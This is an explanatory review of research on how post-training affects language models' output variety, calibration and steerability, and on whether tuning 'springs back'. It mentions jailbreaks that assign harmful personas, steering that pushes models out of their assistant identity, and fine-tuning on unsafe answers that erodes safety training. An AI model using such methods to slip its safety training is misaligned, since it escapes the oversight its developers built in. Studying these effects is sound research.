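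### Which stage is responsible?

These results don't support blaming preference tuning for most of the loss of variety. DPO removed only 4 points from the Think model, but it removed 23 from the Instruct model, more than a third of what was left. Karouzos and colleagues think the effects differ because Think had little variety left to lose by that stage. The two models were also tuned on different preference pairs, which could be part of the reason.

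The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table shows some of them for the Instruct line.

| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Conversations about values | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Algebra | −10 | −42 | −9 |
| Grade-school math | −39 | +21 | −37 |

DPO reduced variety mostly on summaries and on problems with one right answer. For stories and conversations about values, where variety matters more, most of the loss had already occurred by the end of SFT. The SFT data is therefore the first place to look for anyone who wants a model to keep offering different perspectives.

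Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think lost so much variety at SFT because only two models wrote its examples. This is plausible, but they didn't run a test that changed only the number of teacher models. The teachers had also been tuned themselves, so SFT on their answers may pass on a narrowness they acquired from preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The loss would then appear at the SFT stage even though SFT didn't originally cause it.

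Most of the RL-Zero models had hardly improved, so the 93% for RL-Zero may not be a good result for reinforcement learning. On a single attempt, they solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Studies of other models also find that much of the narrowing happens during SFT. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) sampled 10 answers per prompt from each stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, then used a small base model to measure how hard each answer was to predict from the previous ones. The diversity score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR, so about three quarters of the drop occurred during SFT. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that outputs are already strikingly similar after SFT. In a story-writing test in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, DPO and PPO, a reinforcement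 learning algorithm often used for RLHF, reduced the variety of an SFT model's stories by a further 8% and 7%, respectively.

Comparisons with a base model probably exaggerate the effect of SFT, though. When a base model continues a prompt without answering it, the irrelevant text counts as variety. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the base model also received the bare prompt, while the later versions received it in a chat format. Neither problem affects the drop from SFT to DPO.

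Writing out the reasoning could also make answers more uniform. To check this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered at once. On most tasks the answers stayed about as uniform as before, which suggests that the narrowing comes from the trained weights. In the paper's scores, diversity roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks, although the paper reports that it recovered on no task. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so mistakes may account for much of the new variety.

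### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones?

Some loss of variety is welcome. Suppose a base model answers a math question sixteen times, getting it right nine times and giving seven different wrong answers. A model that is right all sixteen times is less varied but more useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both among all answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers.

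On IFEval, where a response has to meet constraints such as a word limit, the paper reports that 83% of the loss of variety remained among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it attributes only 38% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the removal of errors. The paper's detailed scores imply higher shares for the final Think and Instruct models, over 90% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP. In both sets of figures, real narrowing accounts for more of the loss on IFEval than on MBPP. On HumanEval, another programming test, the paper puts the share due to narrowing below 10%.

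These percentages are rough because the base model got only 19% of its attempts at the MBPP programming problems right, and a problem counts toward the second measure only if at least two of the 16 answers are correct. The base model's score therefore comes mostly from easier problems, which may have fewer different solutions. If so, the percentages understate the narrowing among correct answers.

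Losing variety among correct answers matters even when a user wants only one. Developers can improve accuracy by sampling many answers and choosing the most common one, but this works less well when the samples are nearly identical. On grade-school math, it raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points.

Think also had less room to improve, so a comparison between equally accurate models is fairer. On algebra, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on math both solved about 49% of problems in one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and choosing the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

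### Counting distinct valid answers

Sorensen and colleagues use a coverage measure that penalizes both wrong answers and repeated ones, since neither helps someone who wants ideas. They applied it to 22 tasks with many valid answers, which a program can check. The table shows the average number of distinct valid answers per 100 samples for Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

| What the prompt contains | Base models | Tuned models |
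|---|---|---|
| A description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| A description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

With only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, and the tuned models produced about twice as many valid answers. With three examples, the base models produced more than the tuned models. The base models could already produce a wider range of answers, but they needed examples to stay on task.

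Given only a description, the tuned models differed greatly in how many distinct valid answers they gave. Llama averaged 24 and Gemma about 6. Llama also lost the least on the steering tasks.

Sorensen and colleagues also had people judge answers to open-ended chat requests, but only from Gemma models. The base model's prompt began with four sample exchanges. Fewer of its answers were valid compared with the tuned model's, but it still produced a larger number of different valid answers.

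In the side experiment, fine-tuning base models on single-answer benchmarks cut the count with three examples from 37.2 to 21.2, about the same as for the released tuned models. When the prompt also contained a description, the count fell only from 44.2 to 39.5. Training on tasks with one correct answer may therefore be part of the cause. It can narrow a model considerably when the model has to work out the task from examples, but it doesn't reproduce the whole loss.

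### Better stories that are more alike

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in stories. In the Olmo 3 study, an AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons, but the tuned models' stories varied much less. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the effective number of different stories in each set of sixteen, which is 1 if they are all the same and 16 if they are all unrelated. This number was 6.9 for the base model and 2.6 for each tuned model.

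The judge compares two stories at a time, so the win rate doesn't measure whether a model keeps writing similar stories. It also reveals little about the later stages, because the Instruct model already won 93.1% of comparisons after SFT and had little room to improve. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate by about four points and removed about a quarter of the remaining semantic diversity.

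In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write or tell a story, without giving further detail, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. Half the stories contained a lighthouse, almost half a keeper, and more than a quarter a character named Elias. The name was about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary English novels.

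Language models also often name characters Elara. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) covered 19 models and found that 18% of all named characters in the English stories were called Elara. In the US birth records used for comparison, the most popular name, Jacob, accounted for 0.7% of registered names.

Olmo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of these words. They were rare in the web text used for base training but appeared more often in stories in the post-training data, especially in the later stages.

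| Training stage | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred responses only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

In their abstract, Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data as where these words occur. The words' higher share in the DPO data makes that plausible, and reward training can turn a slight advantage into near certainty, so a small dataset could have a large effect. But they acknowledge that frequency alone can't explain the pattern, since even 10.9% is far below 88.3%. The SFT data also contains more stories with these words than the DPO data does, 2,092 compared with 548.

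The count also covered only the preferred response in each DPO pair, but DPO would favor lighthouses only if they appeared more often in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones. Sampling stories from Olmo 3 after each stage would test the idea more directly.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Both are common in the other stories in the training data, so a model that avoided them might write about a harmless lighthouse keeper instead. They leave testing this to later work.

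### Similar content in different words

Whether answers have become more alike depends on whether researchers compare their meaning or their wording. The semantic diversity of Think's stories was 63% lower than the base model's, but a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Whether a model's answers take different sides matters more for steering. Karouzos and colleagues measured this with a classifier that detects whether one answer contradicts or implies another. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. In conversations about values, the base model scored 1.09. Instruct fell to 0.93 after SFT, rose to 0.97 after DPO and finished at 0.95, so preference tuning did not make its answers agree more than they had after SFT. Think finished at 1.04, so it may still have taken different positions, or its answers may just have been inconsistent.

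*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from the same model and from different models, using 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. In five model families, answers from the same model became more alike between 2024 and 2026 on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The largest change was in stock endings, such as an offer to help further, which some models now use much more than others.

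They also followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through post-training, and here preference tuning had a clear effect. DPO reduced the average distance in meaning between the two models' answers by about a third, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.164. But the models became more different in their use of headers and stock openings and endings. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so similarities in their training data may explain some of the convergence.

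To test the measures of similarity, this study had eight people rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning and in form. The usual measure, which compares the overall meaning of whole responses, had a correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings and only 0.14 with the form ratings. Matching responses sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the meaning ratings, at 0.61. The Olmo 3 study relies mainly on a whole-response measure, so its 62% loss is best read as a rough estimate of how much the content narrowed.

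*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out another weakness in claims that different models all give the same answers. In a well-known experiment, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers fell into two main groups. The experiment had no matching set of human answers, so it can't show whether people would have been more original. Comparing a model before and after a training stage can reveal a loss of variety without human answers, but it can't show whether the model ends up less varied than people. The lighthouse study does have a human comparison, in which Elias and the other common words were rare in both published novels and amateur stories on Reddit.

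## Confidence compared with accuracy after preference tuning

When a question has only one right answer, varied answers are of little use, but users still need to know which answers to double-check. A model's confidence can guide them if it is lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. People who oversee models could use the same signal to decide which outputs to review.

### Expected calibration error

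The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them (70%) right, a gap of 20 points. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

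A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model gets 64 answers right in total, so it could bring its ECE to zero by reporting 64% for every answer, but its confidence then wouldn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), also depends on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better. It is 0.250 for the original model, 0.230 for a model that reports 64% for every answer, and 0.225 for one that reports 70% and 55% for the two groups.

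The result also depends on what counts as confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I'm 90% sure"), and behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly in another, and chatbot users don't see the token probabilities.

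### GPT-4 and later models

The best-known evidence of harm to calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and used the probabilities the model gave the letters A to D as its confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

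GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, and post-training greatly improved its score on a test of common misconceptions. OpenAI used RLHF but published almost nothing else about the training, so it is unclear which stage reduced calibration.

Developers have mostly stopped publishing comparisons of calibration before and after preference tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine newer releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. Outside researchers can't make the comparison for models whose base versions are private, so the newer comparisons come from open models.

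Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of these on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with both its chat template and the base model's plain prompt, which separates the effect of training from that of the format.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
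| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in all six models, but so did ECE. Most of the increase appeared even without the chat template. The tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma got 58% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.42, so it must have been close to 100% confident in nearly every answer. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but an error that large makes sense only if it scored the top answer alone.)

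### Llama as a counterexample

Llama 3.1 8B gives a different result on Spectrum Suite. Sorensen and colleagues report expected calibration error (ECE) for the five multiple-choice tasks on which they also compared accuracy and loss.

| Task | Gemma 3 12B, base → tuned | Qwen3 14B, base → tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey answers | 0.015 → 0.223 | 0.020 → 0.191 | 0.012 → 0.024 |
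| Agreement with UK policy statements | 0.069 → 0.239 | 0.050 → 0.198 | 0.084 → 0.055 |
| Whether a number belongs to a set | 0.029 → 0.163 | 0.026 → 0.108 | 0.024 → 0.017 |
| Preferred chatbot response | 0.041 → 0.194 | 0.046 → 0.189 | 0.075 → 0.049 |
| Preferred flight | 0.040 → 0.271 | 0.035 → 0.228 | 0.070 → 0.038 |

Tuning made calibration worse in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but better in four of five for Llama. The exception was the World Values Survey, where tuned Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was still only 0.024.

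Any general claim that preference tuning ruins calibration has to account for this, because Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 included DPO. The ten bad results also come from only two tuned models, so they are less independent than they look. In each column, a single training recipe could explain all five results.

Llama's calibration did get worse on MMLU after tuning, though. The chat template doesn't explain the difference between the two tests, because tuned Llama used the plain format on Spectrum Suite and its ECE on MMLU rose with a plain prompt too. One possible reason is that the Spectrum Suite prompts contained earlier answers from the same task, which may have limited the model's confidence, while the MMLU prompts contained no examples. Testing Llama on MMLU with and without examples would help check this explanation.

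### Asking the model how sure it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the model directly for its confidence. They presented each of the four options in turn as an answer and had the model rate how likely that answer was to be correct, either as a percentage or with a phrase from "very low" to "very high". They also measured *P(True)* by asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability it assigned to the token "true".

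Tuned models in the chat format did worse than base models with all three methods. Average ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages and from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True). These figures aren't comparable with the earlier MMLU ones, because three quarters of the answers presented were wrong. A model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, not far above the tuned models' 0.61 for stated percentages.

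The models were also more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own. When the researchers moved the same answer from the user's message to the assistant's, average confidence rose by 16 to 27 points, depending on the method. In GPT-5.2, it rose by 8 to 22 points. The researchers call this "ownership bias" and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model to rate its confidence. Doing so lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26.

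Part of that improvement is arithmetic, because lowering confidence across the board improves ECE when most of the answers are wrong. The gains were smaller on three other tests, at 0.06 to 0.18, and the researchers saw no clear separation between confidence in right and wrong answers. The trick therefore makes models less overconfident, but may not help much in finding their mistakes.

Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), it shifted as conversations got longer, mainly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. P(True) ranked correct answers well throughout and changed mainly when the user suggested a wrong alternative.

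### Which kind of training does the damage?

SFT caused much of the lost variety in stories and conversations, but reinforcement learning and DPO look worse for calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of an already tuned Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, or DPO. SFT cut average ECE on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

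One proposed explanation for the difference in calibration is that SFT's log loss trains a model to match frequencies, whereas maximizing reward can turn a slight advantage in one answer's favor into near certainty.

But the SFT model had been trained on the same seven tasks used in the test, and on judging whether an answer was correct. SFT on ordinary conversations may not help in the same way, because chat logs rarely show how often each possible answer to a question is right.

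Another problem with DPO is that preference datasets usually contain only one judgment of each pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the one person asked chose A. If the starting model is evenly split and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, DPO's loss on this pair is the negative logarithm of A's share of the two probabilities. The loss is 0.51 when A's share is 60%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Because the loss keeps falling as A's share rises, training on this pair alone would push the share past 60%.

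Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this preference collapse carries over to exam questions. In their account, a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one of the letters A to D, whether or not that answer is correct. This fits the overconfidence they observed, but they didn't separately test whether collapse on preference pairs causes collapse on answer letters.

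They also chose four models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was decent. Their results therefore can't show how common the problem is. Three of the four models were trained with DPO. The paper lists the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, but its developers used only supervised fine-tuning.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues divide models into two groups according to whether they could be perfectly calibrated without becoming less accurate. The boundary is the highest accuracy that a model of a given kind can reach with zero ECE. A model below that accuracy is in the *calibratable regime*, where further training could remove its calibration error without lowering its accuracy. Above it, some calibration error is unavoidable. If the boundary were 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could be perfectly calibrated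 and stay as accurate, but one with 70% would have to become less accurate.

Nobody knows where the boundary lies for a real model, and the boundary limits only what the model itself can learn. Someone could still take a model that is right 83% of the time, set its confidence to 83% on every answer, and get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

Their repair, *calibration-aware fine-tuning* (CFT), trains the tuned model on 3,000 exam questions with a log loss on the correct letter. They left out a calibration term because adding one made little difference, so the reported version is ordinary SFT despite its name.

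A second version, *regularized* CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of each question, which raises accuracy much more. To limit the overconfidence this causes, RCFT sorts the questions into bins by confidence and penalizes the model when its confidence differs from the accuracy in the bin. The table shows results on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy, original → CFT → RCFT |
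|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% → 64% → 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% → 45% → 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% → 66% → 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% → 65% → 83% |

CFT removed 65% to 88% of the calibration error and slightly improved accuracy. It also did little harm to chat quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, the CFT models won between 46% and 62% of direct comparisons with the originals.

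The trade-off between accuracy and calibration appears only when developers try to raise accuracy. RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points but left more calibration error than CFT in every model. Much of that gain was specific to the training datasets, since accuracy rose by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

### Can temperature scaling repair the damage?

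*Temperature scaling* is a fix that takes less compute and doesn't change the model's weights. It divides the scores behind the probabilities by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimize the error in the probabilities on questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. For example, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% into about 77%, 8%, 8% and 8%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

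Xiao and colleagues tested it on the same four models. The new dataset here is ARC-Challenge.

| Model | ECE on familiar datasets, original → scaled | ECE on new dataset, original → scaled | ECE on new dataset, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 | 0.023 |
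| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 | 0.042 |

On familiar datasets, temperature scaling removed roughly half of the error. On the new dataset, it removed from 12% of the error for OLMo 2 to 74% for Vicuna, and it matched or beat CFT on two models but did much worse on the other two. A single temperature is a reasonable first fix, but a developer can't assume that one fitted on medical questions will suit science questions.

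Temperature scaling can also be the wrong kind of correction. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on rating the emotional arousal expressed in sentences. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the model's token probabilities only from 0.334 to 0.211, while *Platt scaling*, which can shift confidence up or down as well as rescale it, reduced it to 0.019. For P(True), the error fell from 0.819 to 0.391 with temperature scaling and to 0.007 with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling can lower a yes-or-no probability no further than 50%, which is still far too high for a model that is right a tenth of the time.

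In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. Adjusting these scores based on confidence alone can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but it can still correct the average confidence. After the researchers transformed and recalibrated the confidence scores, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on every benchmark they used.

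These repairs mostly correct the confidence values without adding information about which answers are right. Xie and colleagues measured that information with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. SFT raised it from 0.806 to 0.879. When confidence comes from a yes-or-no self-evaluation, as in three of their seven tasks, changing the temperature can't affect AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

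### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Overconfident behavior may have a separate cause in how benchmarks are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right improves the expected score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU.

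On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who judged models by accuracy alone would reject it. Kalai and colleagues recommend that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

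This explains guessing better than it explains inflated token probabilities. A model's accuracy is the same whether it gives its top answer a probability of 51% or 99%, so benchmarks like these neither penalize overconfidence nor directly reward it.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. A base model that doesn't know someone's birthday might spread its probability over 365 dates. That is well calibrated, but the date it writes will almost certainly be wrong, and "I don't know" would be a better reply. The argument doesn't justify poor calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the model has to pick an option and putting 99% probability on a wrong one helps nobody.

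## Changing a tuned model from inside or by training it again

When a model doesn't respond to prompts, developers can change its activations while it runs or change its weights. One method can work when the other doesn't. For example, activation steering had little effect on one group of the models that Liu, Xu and colleagues trained on partisan survey answers, but further fine-tuning flipped most of that group's answers.

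### What activation steering does

Each layer of a model turns one list of numbers, h, into another. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the basic step as Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. Activation steering adds a vector v with strength m:

Wh + b + mv

Steering therefore has the same effect as changing the bias. Fine-tuning can also change W, and the effect of that change depends on the input. A steering vector that favors the coast gives the same push whether the traveler has asked for a beach or a ski resort. So steering is probably better at shifting a model's default than at making its answers depend more on the prompt.

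Xu and colleagues found that, in two tuned models, the log-odds of the desired kind of answer at first rise roughly in proportion to m, then level off. The models' ability to write a coherent, relevant answer is highest near m = 0 and declines as the push gets stronger in either direction. The researchers suggest that a large push produces activations unlike any the later layers were trained on. They saw the same trade-off when they scaled up changes to the weights, so it isn't specific to steering vectors.

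A single vector can reproduce a large effect of tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures how often Llama 3.1 8B follows a biasing cue in its prompt. The base model did so at a rate of 0.18. The researchers took the average difference in activations between the SFT model and the base model and added it to the base model at one layer. This raised the rate to about 0.87, while a random vector of similar size had no effect. A second vector, the change in the base model's activations when eight ordinary turns of dialogue came before the prompt, produced at least half of that increase, so much of the effect may come from putting the model into a conversation.

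### Steering Olmo 3 after each training stage

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tested whether post-training makes models harder to steer from inside. The method trains an adapter, a small change to the model's weights that a user can adjust toward a trait or its opposite. For honesty, Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs of prompts, without example answers or preference judgments. In each pair, one prompt described the model as honest and the other described it as dishonest.

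The test has 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas in which honesty may conflict with values such as loyalty. It also has 40 control questions, about things like arithmetic and favorite colors, whose answers should stay the same. The score, *Steering F1*, is based on the number of honesty answers that flip in the intended direction minus the number that flip the wrong way. If 12 of 100 honesty answers flip correctly and 2 flip wrongly, the net gain is 10 and recall is 10%. If 10 control answers also flip, precision is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The harmonic mean of recall and precision gives a score of about 17 out of 100, before adjustments for weak shifts and for how confident the original answers were. The score is zero if the wrong flips equal or outnumber the correct ones.

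Clark ran this test on seven versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The base model scored 0.

| Training line | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Clark suggests that safety training in the Instruct line adds filters that block persona changes, while training on reasoning leaves the model's internal representations more flexible. DPO lowered the score in both lines, so preference tuning might make models harder to steer from inside.

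The scores are too small to support much of this. Even the best is far below the 31.2 that a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model reached on the same test. The Instruct line's decline corresponds to a fall from 5.3% to 2.5% in the share of honesty answers that changed. Clark also reports that scores typically have a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across training runs, about as large as the biggest change between consecutive Olmo stages. The method's default settings often fail on models with more than 4 billion parameters, so a low score for Olmo may reflect the adapter more than the model. Clark thinks the base model may have scored zero because it couldn't follow instructions, which makes that score hard to interpret too.

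The adapter succeeded in one case where prompts failed. Telling the final Think model to be honest moved its answers on honesty questions in the same direction as telling it to be dishonest, while the adapter's two settings moved them in opposite directions. But switching the adapter from dishonest to honest shifted the log-odds by 0.8 on honesty questions and by even more on the control questions (1.0 on arithmetic and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences). The adapter may have been changing how the model answers questions in general.

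Results for other models don't suggest that models that resist prompts more also resist internal steering more. Clark's best steering scores were 43.9 for Gemma 3 12B, 25.7 for Qwen3 14B and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Sorensen and colleagues compared the same three models and found that tuning did the least damage to Llama's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The ranking of Clark's scores is rough because Clark searched for good settings separately for each model.

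Prompting can work better than internal steering. On the small Gemma model, ordinary activation steering scored 0, a simple prompt scored 4.5, and a prompt written by GPT-4o mini scored 13.0.

### The Assistant Axis

Larger models are easy to push out of their default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles while answering 240 questions, then averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, these averages differed mainly along one dimension, with consultants and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. The models' default assistant character was almost at the consultants' end.

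The *Assistant Axis* is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average across the roles it played. Adding or subtracting this vector changes how readily a model takes on another identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. With moderate steering away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made it talk about praying to the god of the code. Steering toward the assistant end made all three models less likely to comply with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks tested assigned a harmful persona and worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

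This axis apparently existed in some form before post-training. When the researchers added the vector to base models and had them complete "My job is to", the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant seems to be built largely from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned.

Conversation alone can also move a model along the axis. In conversations with simulated users, models stayed close to the assistant end when discussing code, but drifted away when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

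*Activation capping* is meant to keep the model closer to its assistant character. Whenever the activations fall below a chosen point on the axis, the method raises them to that point and changes nothing else. This cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. None of the four tests role-play, though, and the cap could easily make it harder to get the model to adopt legitimate personas.

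These results are compatible with tuned models producing caricatures when they simulate people, because a model can readily drop its assistant identity and still play the new character in a narrow, exaggerated way.

### Does tuning spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that tuned models are *elastic*, meaning they tend to return to what they learned in base training when trained again. They divide elasticity into *resistance*, a tendency to keep the original behavior during tuning, and *rebound*, a tendency to return to that behavior faster when tuning has moved the model further from it.

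To test whether models resist tuning, researchers fine-tuned Llama models on three equal portions of a dataset and saved a version after each portion. They had the saved versions answer new prompts, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backward). If a model resists tuning, going backward should be easier. The training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, by 0.1% to 30%. For Llama 2 7B trained on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 going from the third version back to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third.

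However, those two losses come from different sets of answers. If the earlier version's answers were more predictable, any model would have a lower loss on them, even without any resistance. Training in both directions was also between partly tuned models, so neither direction shows a return to the base model.

In the rebound experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In a parallel test, they used safe answers followed by unsafe ones. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the second round and ended up lower. The scores dropped steeply at first, then leveled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more base training.

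This is surprising, because one would expect more safety training to make a model harder to corrupt. But the experiment measured how positive or safe the answers were, not how close the model had come to its original distribution. A model that learns to write negative reviews from negative examples may be returning to its original behavior, or it may just be learning from the new data.

### The compression argument

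Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one, so a model with a lower log loss can store the same text in a smaller file. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves more space overall by fitting a large dataset than a small one.

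Call the base training data D₁, the tuning data D₂ and some new data D₃. Ji and colleagues prove that as a little new data is added, the model's fit to D₂ changes faster than its fit to D₁ by a factor on the order of

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where |D| is the size of a dataset. If base training used 1,000 times as much data as tuning, the new data should disturb the effects of tuning roughly 1,000 times as fast. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

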